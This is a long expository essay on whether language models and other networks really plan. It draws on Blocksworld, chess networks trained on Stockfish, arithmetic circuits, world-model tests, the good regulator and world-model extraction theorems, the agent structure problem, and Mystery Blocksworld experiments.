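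Changing the names in a Blocksworld plan never spoils it, but in most other plans, the choice for one blank affects the choices for the rest. A template for a heist might have blanks for the building, the disguise, the way out, the vehicle and the time. With a hundred phrases for each, one template and 500 phrases produce 100^5, or ten billion, different plans. A large number of plans therefore doesn't rule out a table. Most of these plans would fail, though, because the phrases wouldn't fit together. For example, the plan might call for a speedboat to escape from a mountain museum, or a night guard's uniform as a disguise at noon.

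A table can deal with some of these failures too. Five blanks make ten pairs, and each pair has 100 × 100 possible combinations, so a list of which combinations are compatible needs only 100,000 yes-or-no entries. Extending it to every group of three choices adds ten million more, which is still little for a large network to store. The list would not help with a failure that depends on a longer chain of events, such as a guard who notices the van because an earlier step set off an alarm.

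A program that fills in the blanks, consults the list and tries again when two choices clash does more than look up an answer. Like a search, it generates candidates and rejects some of them. But the list records only that the speedboat and the mountain museum don't go together, not what would happen if a thief tried to use them.

### Which tables are too large

A language model also needs answers only to the problems people give it, not to every possible problem. A 300-word plan has about 1,800 characters and takes up about 1,800 bits, at about one bit per character. A trillion parameters could hold two billion such plans if they held nothing else. Many people ask for a plan for three days in Rome or a week of cheap dinners, and a stock answer with a few blanks filled in would satisfy many of them. Finding that a model gives good plans for everyday requests therefore does little to rule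 out storage.

A network with a trillion parameters and the measured capacity cannot hold a complete table with a separate entry for every start and goal if the problems have nine or more blocks. If the entries have blanks in place of block names, a complete table is too large from thirteen blocks. A table of either kind that fit in the network could cover only a negligible share of random twenty-block problems. But the network has room for complete tables for smaller problems, stored answers to common requests, and templates whose parts combine into billions of plans. It could also store answers for some parts of a problem and calculate the rest.

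If a model solves random twenty-block problems, it must be using some regularity beyond the fact that names are interchangeable, though its size doesn't show which one. The stacking rule relies on the fact that a clear block can always go on the table, which is a fact about actions, as the fourth step of the compression argument requires. But a system can follow the rule without forecasting where any move will lead, so the fifth step fails. A trillion parameters could easily hold either the stacking rule or a procedure that forecasts the result of every move.

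## What could a compact network be doing instead of planning?

The stacking rule, which puts every block on the table and then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up, never makes an illegal move. The first half takes each stack apart from the top, so it picks up only blocks with nothing on them. Every block is then clear when the second half begins.

Suppose there are n blocks, in s stacks at the start and g stacks in the goal. The bottom block of each stack stays on the table, so unstacking takes n − s moves and building takes n − g. The total is less than 2n. Turning one tower of twenty blocks into another takes 38 moves, and the three-block problem takes 1 + 2 = 3, the fewest possible. Anyone who follows the rule automatically avoids the trap of putting B on C too early, because they build nothing until every block is on the table. Someone who saw only those three moves might still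 think the solver had noticed the trap.

### Does the rule meet the definition of planning?

A program can write out the rule's whole plan by rearranging the words of the problem. It lists each starting stack from the top down, leaves out the bottom block, and writes "put on the table" after each name. Then it lists each goal stack from the second block up and, after each name, writes "put on" and the name of the block below. It doesn't have to track where the blocks are after each move, so nothing in it needs to represent what a move would lead to. It copies the second half of the plan from the goal, but it never compares an outcome with the goal to choose a move. By the definition used here, the program doesn't plan.

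The rule works only because a clear block can always go on the table, but a program can follow the rule without containing that fact. Yetman similarly distinguishes acting in a way that fits a rule from acting because one represents the rule. Someone may jiggle a leg whenever they are anxious without having adopted a policy of doing so.

A more careful version of the rule leaves a block alone if it and everything under it are already in the right place. This version compares only the present arrangement with the goal, as a thermostat compares the present temperature with its setting. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) puts the rule's plans at no more than twice the minimum length, but that is strictly true only of the careful version, since the simple one would take apart a finished tower and rebuild it. Any plan has to move every block that is out of place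 or above one that is, and the careful version moves each of these at most twice.

Written reasoning can make following the rule look more thoughtful than it is. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), a study of written reasoning in planning, includes a first-person solution that follows the rule. The solution includes the remarks that only a clear block can be unstacked and that Block A must therefore wait until Block C has moved. A program could produce the same remarks by adding a stock sentence to each step, even though they sound like someone thinking about consequences.

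### Asking for the shortest plan

An examiner could exclude the stacking rule by accepting only the shortest plans. Suppose A stands on C and B stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is in the other's way. The rule puts both blocks on the table and then stacks them, which takes four moves. The shortest plan puts only A on the table, moves B onto C, and then moves A onto D, which takes three.

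Blocks that wait for each other in this way form a deadlock. In a larger problem, one block may belong to several deadlocks, and putting it on the table breaks all of them. A shortest plan has to break every deadlock with as few extra moves as possible. Gupta and Nau proved in 1992 that finding shortest plans in Blocksworld is NP-hard. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) states this as the yes-or-no question of whether any plan can reach the goal within a given number of steps. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer this question for every problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of blocks.

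Working plans are often only slightly longer than the shortest ones, though. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) reports that in tests by Slaney and Thiébaux, the simple rule's plans were about 1.22 times as long as the shortest ones. An examiner who checks only that the tower gets built, or who tolerates a few wasted moves, will accept the rule's plans.

Even if she insists on the minimum number of moves, other rules might pass. For example, a solver could move a block straight to its final place whenever that place is ready, and otherwise move any misplaced block with nothing on top of it to the table. This rule solves the deadlock above in three moves without forecasting anything. It will sometimes put the wrong block on the table, but NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so we can infer little from it about how often a good rule finds the shortest plan for a random problem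 with twenty blocks. Testing the worst cases wouldn't separate planners from other systems either. A network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so if those cases require exponential work, it can't solve them all in a short answer, whether it plans or not.

### Chess without search

Nobody knows a short rule for playing chess well. Strong programs have usually searched through possible moves and replies, but a network can learn from the results of such searches. An amortised policy is trained to give the answers that search would have found, without searching when it is used. The term comes from accounting, where a company spreads the cost of a purchase over its years of use. Similarly, the searches take a lot of computation, but developers run them only once, before training, so that computation is spread over every later use of the policy.

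Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this with 10 million games from the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to make one at a time. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates from a position and a move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

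In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. AlphaZero, an earlier chess program, solved 95.6 per cent with search and 56.1 per cent with its policy network alone. Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent.

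Memorization can't explain these results. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in language models. At that rate, the network could store about a billion bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit for each estimate it was trained on.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three ways of building a player, using a smaller network with 9 million parameters:

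| What the network estimates | How the program picks a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning after a given move | Takes the move with the highest estimate | 83.3% |
| The chance of winning from a given position | Works out the position after each legal move and takes the one that is worst for the opponent | 77.5% |
| Which move Stockfish would choose | Takes the most probable move | 65.7% |

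The player in the middle row plans only one move ahead. Ordinary code works out what each move leads to, the network rates the results by the chance of winning, and the program chooses a move based on these ratings. The player in the top row also compares moves, but it has only a number for each one. The same was true of the Blocksworld planner in McDermott's transformation once the compiler had reduced it to three numbers, and on a strict reading it was no longer planning at that point. The player in the bottom row doesn't rate outcomes, at least outside the network.

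So the player that clearly plans solved fewer puzzles than one that may not plan. The difference seems to come mainly from the training data, because every position yields many training estimates for the player in the top row and only one for each of the others. Ruoss and colleagues trained all three on equal amounts of data and found that the difference in data largely accounted for the gap. Whatever the cause, an examiner can't tell from the number of puzzles a player solves whether it plans.

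The large network could fail to finish games it was winning easily. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same score, 100 per cent, however many moves it took. With one checkmate available in three moves and another in five, the network might start on one, switch to the other a move later, and end up letting the opponent escape with a draw. Someone who had planned the three-move checkmate would have carried it out. The team dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the best five moves all scored above 99 per cent, so a searching program helped finish some of the games.

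### Did the planning happen before training?

On one view, the chess network doesn't plan because Stockfish already did the planning. The network condenses the results of 24 years of Stockfish's search, just as the postcard for three blocks records the work of whoever filled it in. Ruoss and colleagues write that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and that its success with puzzles depends entirely on good estimates.

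This is convincing for positions that Stockfish evaluated. But most positions in a new game are new, so the network has no earlier search result to repeat. It has to generalise from the positions Stockfish did search. It might recognise features that usually go with winning, such as an exposed enemy king. Critics who describe language models as doing "approximate retrieval" would expect something like this. The network might also work out what the opponent can do next.

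The puzzle scores don't establish the opposite view, that the network plans because it computes what the search computes. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training can distil an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into a network, and that large networks are a powerful technique for "general algorithm approximation". That phrase can mean approximating an algorithm's answers or approximating the steps that lead to them. The scores are evidence only that the answers are close, and a complete lookup table would match the answers perfectly without taking any of the steps.

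A network that looked ahead internally would probably need several layers, because it would have to work out a move before it could work out the reply. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with two and four layers solved 54.7 and 40.5 per cent of the puzzles, while networks with eight, sixteen and thirty-two solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent. We would expect this if deep networks look ahead a few moves. But recognising a complicated pattern may also take several layers, since a network builds such patterns out of simpler ones.

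Calling a network an amortised policy therefore tells us how it was trained, but not whether it plans. Its developers may have removed the search from the surrounding program while the network learned to do something similar during training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, mentions a study of look-ahead inside one of the team's older networks.

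### Arithmetic from partial rules

Stacking blocks and searching for checkmates are both single procedures. A network could instead combine many shortcuts, rules that give the right answer to many problems without carrying out the procedure that defines it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answered short arithmetic questions such as "226 − 68 =" in this way.

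The researchers first found the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. To test a part, they ran the model on another question, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded that part's activations. They then ran the model on the original question, replacing that part's original values with the recorded ones. If this made the original answer, 158, less likely and 38 more likely, the part had helped to produce the original answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on these questions.

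Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each layer did most of the computation. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer, which can be high or low for a given text. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number in the question was even or fell within a certain range.

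These rules can do the sum only in combination. Suppose one rule adds to the score of numbers from 150 to 180, another to numbers that end in 8, and a third to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third. The right answer then gets the highest total score, although no part of the network has borrowed a ten or subtracted one column from another.

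Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the questions that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Switching off a small set of neurons chosen to match the particular question reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. The model gave wrong answers because the rules that applied gave the right number too little support in total, not because there were too few rules.

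The researchers decided which patterns to look for, so they may have missed a tidier method that the models were using. They note that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as children do. A model that reads digits separately might use another method. Other researchers have found small networks that learned a real algorithm for certain kinds of addition. So the same training method may produce something different elsewhere from what the experiment found in these models.

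The result still fills a gap in the compression argument. An addition table for numbers up to 1,000 has about a million entries, and Llama 3 could have stored thousands of copies, so the model's size didn't rule out a table. Its correct answers were also compatible with the school method. Researchers had to examine its activations to find out that it used neither.

A network could solve Blocksworld problems in a similar way. One rule might favour moving whatever stands on a block that has to move, and another might favour putting a block in its goal position. In the three-block problem, the first rule supports putting C on the table and the second supports putting B on C. If the first rule has more weight, the network makes the right move without working out that putting B on C first would leave A stuck.

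### Routes from an incoherent map

Yetman gives an example in which a successful journey doesn't show how the driver found the way. Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she comes home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried one road after another, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to lead to the school from many places. If she had come home without them, that wouldn't show she had no map, because the map might have been slightly wrong or the roads closed.

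Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks on a version of this journey. A world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of actions. For a driver, it would be a map. The researchers trained networks on routes through Manhattan's streets, which have 4,580 intersections. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the networks were never given the map. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets.

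The network trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route for 97 per cent of the pairs of start and destination that weren't in its training data. Nearly all of its individual turns were legal, and the researchers could usually identify its current intersection from its activations.

The researchers then tested whether these abilities came from a coherent map. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same turns are possible from there. The network trained on shortest routes treated such routes alike only about 10 per cent of the time, and the one trained on random walks about half the time. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they got streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others.

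The most practical test forced the network to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
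| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The training routes averaged about 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would have put at least one detour in roughly a third of them. Roughly a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

Much of what the network needed to memorise its turns was in the training data. A shortest route also gives the shortest way on from every intersection along it, so the 2.9 million routes contain about 110 million examples of a next turn. That is an average of five for each of the 21 million pairs of current intersection and destination, although some pairs would have had many examples and others none. The network was also large enough to hold a table of next turns. But a driver who used such a table and kept track of her position would cope with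 detours, because the table gives a next turn from wherever she ends up. The network must have either learned something worse than a good table or failed to track its position after a turn that no shortest route would include.

These failures are evidence against an accurate world model, but weaker evidence against planning. As Maha's case suggests, someone can plan carefully with a bad map. Good routes on new pairs also don't show that a network consulted an accurate map, if 97 per cent of its routes can be the shortest possible while the map they imply is incoherent.

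Legal moves show even less. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until each column holds 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Othello is more demanding, but even there, of two networks that did about equally well on the usual tests, the one trained on artificial games kept making legal moves after almost any detour, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The first network seems to have learned more about the rules because its games were more varied and included bad moves.

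### Orbits without gravity

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could reuse what it had learned. They compare Kepler, who found patterns that predicted the planets' positions, with Newton, who found laws that explained those patterns and applied to much else. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its force predictions.

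In Newton's law, gravitational force depends on the two masses and the distance between the bodies. The network's answers matched a different, meaningless formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of those formulas left out distance altogether. A comparison system that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered the right law every time. The test somewhat favors the comparison system, because a light planet's orbit gives almost no information about the planet's own mass. Missing information could explain some of the network's errors, but not why three formulas left out distance.

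The study also suggests that such networks sometimes keep only as much information about the board as their training task requires. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. A text predictor that only has to write the next step of familiar plans might likewise track what usually comes next and lose the details that matter when something goes wrong. Training on a wider range of problems could lead it to keep those details.

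### Machines that deduce what a planner would do

The shortcuts above involve less work than planning, but Block ends his 1981 paper with machines that may do far more work than a person does and yet, he suggests, don't think. One simulates every particle in your body, another is a robot that works from a theory of your psychology, and a third uses a theory of the brain and the current state of each of your neurons. All three calculate their replies instead of storing them, so the size limits on tables don't apply.

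Suppose somebody asks who your favourite philosopher is. You think about it and say "Heraclitus". The psychological robot converts the question into a description of its sound, deduces that you would respond by making the noise "Heraclitus", and makes that noise. Block then replaces the robot's computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and follows a Chinese manual about your psychology. This person doesn't understand the question or the answer. It seems to Block that the robot simulates your thinking without having your thoughts.

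Block offers this as a sketch of an argument and has doubts about it. In a footnote, he admits that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. William Lycan had pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block also allows that some symbol-manipulating machines are intelligent. He thinks the robot isn't, because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among yours.

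Shieber finds it hard to see how this differs in spirit from John Searle's argument, which Block had criticised, that no system could think merely by manipulating symbols. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that the claim about simulating machines "goes too far", although its hedges might make it literally true.

The robot plans if it deduces your moves by going through your forecasts and comparisons, even if it falls short of thinking. Planning is more like a calculation than a storm, because simulating a calculation still produces its answer, while simulating a storm produces no rain.

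A theory can also predict a planner's moves without reproducing the planner's reasoning. Someone who has watched you solve many Blocksworld problems may notice that you always clear the stacks before you build. A robot given that observation and the stacking rule could predict your moves exactly without looking ahead, even though you looked ahead to choose them.

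## Does any theorem lead from good performance to internal planning?

The stacking rule solves Blocksworld problems without look-ahead, but perhaps only a planner could do well on a wide enough range of tasks. If somebody proved this, success on those tasks would show that a system plans. Several theorems seem to come close. They show that a successful system must be, or contain, a model of its surroundings, but only in a weaker sense than those words suggest.

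### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, proved a theorem about regulators, which act on a system to keep its outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with a room. The system is in a state s, the regulator takes an action r, and together these fix an outcome z = ψ(r, s). The probabilities p(r | s) of each action in each state describe the regulator. Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes,

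H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and higher if outcomes are harder to predict. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves lower entropy. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping h from states to actions. In other words, it always takes the same action in the same state.

Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time. Heating the room when it is cold makes it comfortable, and so does leaving it alone when it is warm. If a regulator always leaves the warm room alone but heats the cold room only half the time, at random, the room ends up comfortable three times in four and chilly otherwise, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator always heats the cold room, the room always ends up comfortable and the entropy is zero.

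The proof generalises this. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability between the two actions, in whichever direction makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy, which is impossible because it was already at its minimum. So all the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them changes no outcomes and leaves a mapping from states to actions.

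Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They admit that "model" has so many possible definitions that choosing the right one might seem to make almost any such claim true. Under their definition, the postcard table for three blocks is a model of Blocksworld because it assigns one move to each arrangement, even though it doesn't forecast anything.

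The mapping could assign the same action to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. Low entropy also indicates only that the outcome is consistent, not that it is successful, so a regulator that always knocks the tower down scores perfectly. Conant and Ashby themselves accept that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

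Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, reformulated the theorem for agents that sense only part of their surroundings. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they showed that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its environment. But the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation. People can describe a thermostat as believing the room is cold without supposing it contains anything like a belief.

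### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger theorem about an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ doesn't change over time.

The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal requires some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of simple goals, or several such sequences of which the agent must complete at least one. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ on goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

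The theorem states that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and observe its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Consider a clumsy gripper that moves block A on and off block B. The two states are "stacked" and "apart". When the blocks are apart, the action *stack* puts A on B with probability p = 0.7 and otherwise leaves it on the table. When they are stacked, *unstack* always puts A back on the table. Either action does nothing in the other state. An examiner who doesn't know p begins with the blocks stacked and sets a goal with two alternatives:

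- start with *stack*, then succeed in at most k of the next ten attempts to put A on B;
- start with *unstack*, then succeed in more than k of them.

The agent's first action doesn't affect those ten attempts, but it commits the agent to one alternative. A good agent picks the likelier one.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | *unstack* |
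| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | *unstack* |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | *stack* |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | *stack* |

The examiner raises k from zero until the agent first chooses *stack*. A perfect agent switches at 7, so she estimates p as 7/10 without watching the gripper. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. She can estimate every other transition probability the same way.

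To prove the bound, let X be the number of successes in N attempts and k* the value of k at which the agent switches. It preferred "at most k*" at this point and "more than k* − 1" just before. It follows that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this is one half, which makes k* the median number of successes. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, then gives

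|k* − Np| ≤ √[Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)].

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N then gives the theorem's bound.

For a perfect agent and ten attempts with the gripper, the error is at most 0.145. The bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that often fails. An agent with only 1 per cent of the best possible chance of success would still reveal p to within 0.05 over 10,000 attempts. But the agent can miss rare events. If p were 0.01, the bound for ten attempts would allow an error of 0.03, so the agent might treat success as impossible.

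### Why ordinary planning tests don't meet the conditions

In Blocksworld, a given move from a given arrangement always has the same result, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. The rules could therefore be recovered exactly from any agent that met the theorem's conditions. But building a given tower is a goal of depth 1, however many blocks or moves it takes, because the only sub-goal is that the tower eventually stands. With n = 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. The theorem therefore implies nothing about a system that has only shown that it can build any tower an examiner names, as the stacking rule can.

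The same applies to the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes through Manhattan. Reaching one destination also has depth 1, so the theorem is compatible with a network that finds good routes but has an incoherent map.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the next state. For example, if all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever that effect is, so we can't infer the effect from the agent's choices.

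### Weaker conditions

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success, even though we can learn nothing from its choices.

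He also shows that simpler goals are enough. With the gripper, the examiner could ask for either r successes in a row or a failure on the first attempt. A perfect agent prefers three successes (probability 0.343) to a failure (0.3), but prefers a failure to four successes (0.240). From these two choices, the examiner can work out that p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, so p is between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original bound.

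Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds if the agent can't tell which state it is in. In his proof, an optimal agent chooses only its first action on the basis of what it knows, then moves at random forever. Random moves are good enough because the goals have no time limit, so the agent will eventually make all the required attempts. He notes that the agent only has to understand the arithmetic that determines which alternative is likelier. He suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and shows that it can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

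### A card that contains a world model

A lookup table can also satisfy the theorem's conditions. For the gripper, eleven lines would give the first action for each k from 0 to 10, with *unstack* up to 6 and *stack* from 7. Two more lines, "if stacked, *unstack*" and "if apart, *stack*", would cover every later action. Anyone who follows this table has the best possible chance of achieving each of the eleven goals. The proof requires only competence at such a set of goals, so an examiner can extract p from the table just as she would from a planner.

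The card contains no forecast of what the gripper will do. The examiner can get information about p from where the answers change from *unstack* to *stack*, but only by assuming that the card is good. Similarly, someone could estimate how often it rains in a town from the number of umbrellas its shops stock, even though the stock isn't a forecast of rain.

A system *contains* a world model in the theorem's sense if somebody can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. To *use* one, the system itself must work out what its actions would lead to and choose on that basis. The theorem proves only that the agent contains a world model. Since the proof uses only the agent's choices, it applies equally to any two systems that behave the same way, whether they plan or not. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they prove a model is "encoded in the agent's policy,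 not its specific use".

The difference is easy to miss because the term "world model" is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities as a world model, and they conclude that there is no "model-free" route to a general agent. They contrast this conclusion with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world. But Brooks could accept the theorem, because information that an outsider can recover need not be explicitly represented inside the agent.

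Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the extraction method, but on agents they had built to learn the transition probabilities and plan with them. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, so none met the theorem's conditions. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model an agent already uses, not that every successful agent uses one.

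Limited storage might make an agent that contains a model more likely to use it. The theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to depth n. Even the gripper, with two states and two actions, has 48 simple goals, 2,304 sequences of two, and about 10^693 ways to join those sequences with "or", although many of these are equivalent. No table could have a separate entry for each. For the examiner's goals, a compact agent could instead follow the rule "start with *stack* if k is at least 0.7 times the number of attempts". The rule contains stacking's success rate, and the agent chooses its first action by comparing that rate with what the goal requires, which comes close to planning. The theorem doesn't address whether every compact agent with varied goals must do something similar, because it sets no limit on the agent's size.

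### The agent structure problem

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, have been trying to state such a theorem. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The question became better known when John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

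Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) defines agent-like structure as a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and a representation of values used to select among those outcomes. A system with this structure plans in the sense used here. Altair proposes running every policy in some large class in many environments, discarding the ones that perform badly, and asking what structure the remaining policies must have.

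Lookup tables would pass this filter, since any policy that performs well has a table with the same behaviour. Altair therefore adds a limit on description length. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so it exceeds the limit if the run is long enough.

Let s(π) be the degree of agent structure in a policy π, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Let T be the number of time steps, ε the amount by which performance falls short of the ideal, and ℓ the maximum description length. The hope is to find a function f such that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

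s(π) ≥ f(T, ε, ℓ),

where f approaches 1 as T grows, ε shrinks to zero, and ℓ falls towards the length of an ideal agent's description. The limit can't fall any further, or it would exclude the ideal agent too. With such a function, someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have.

Nobody can prove this statement yet, because "degree of agent structure" has no definition. Altair says it is not even a conjecture, and *Agent structure problem*, a reference page on the same research, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair also lists some easier theorems as possible goals, including one that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. Richens et al. and Cifuentes have since proved versions of this, but only in a sense of "contain" that also applies to lookup tables.

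One obstacle is that simple rules can succeed without planning. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, which anyone can solve by following the left-hand wall. In Blocksworld, a description-length limit may even favour the stacking rule over planning, because the rule is so short. Altair proposes requiring success in more diverse environments, where such rules should do worse. That seems plausible, but no proof shows how diverse the environments must be, and Altair allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure. An amortised policy, like the chess network's, could also be compact.

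The limit on length also needs a careful definition, because a short program can use a planner to fill in an enormous table before the first observation arrives and then only look up answers. The limit excludes such a program if length means the size of the finished table, but not if it means the size of the shortest program that produces the table.

Such a table would not be a counterexample to the weaker claim that the agent-like structure lies either in the system or in its history, because a planner filled the table in. But this weaker claim wouldn't show that a language model plans when it answers. It might not even show that anything planned beforehand, because training can also work by trial and selection.

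## Do language models' plans work on problems they cannot have memorised?

No theorem yet shows that a system has to plan in order to do well, but experiments can rule out some other explanations for its success. An examiner picks one, such as stored answers, and changes the test so that a system relying on them would fail. If the system still passes, she can drop that explanation and test another.

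| Change to the test | Explanation it can rule out | What might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, drawn at random | Stored answers | Templates with blanks |
| Invented names for objects and actions | Reliance on familiar words | Anything that recognises a problem by its structure |
| Much larger problems | Templates for small problems | A rule that works at any size |
| Credit only for the shortest plans | Simple rules that waste moves | Better rules of thumb, or an amortised policy |
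| Unfamiliar rules and goals | Routines for known kinds of problem | A policy trained on many kinds of problem |

Most of these changes achieve little alone. Problems with three, four or five blocks have only about 256,000 pairs of start and goal in total, so a large network could store the best next move for all of them, and testing it on randomly drawn problems wouldn't reveal this. A system that fills names into stored templates would still work if the blocks were renamed. New problems do protect against contamination, which is when test problems, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data.

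### Blocksworld under other names

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave several models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and checked the plans with software. GPT-4, the best of the models, solved 210 of the problems when they were described in plain English.

The team then disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and properties, a version known as Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block became "attack", unstacking one became "feast", and being on the table became "planet". The solutions stayed the same apart from the words, but GPT-4 now solved one problem in 600. With random strings as names, it solved none. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs could plan in any domain.

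Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explained the earlier successes as "approximate retrieval". On his account, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from many sources, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored. Words like "stack" and "table" help the model find relevant material, and disguising them removes that help without changing the planning problem. He compares this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask may have learned something about a candidate's reasoning, but interviewers now mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

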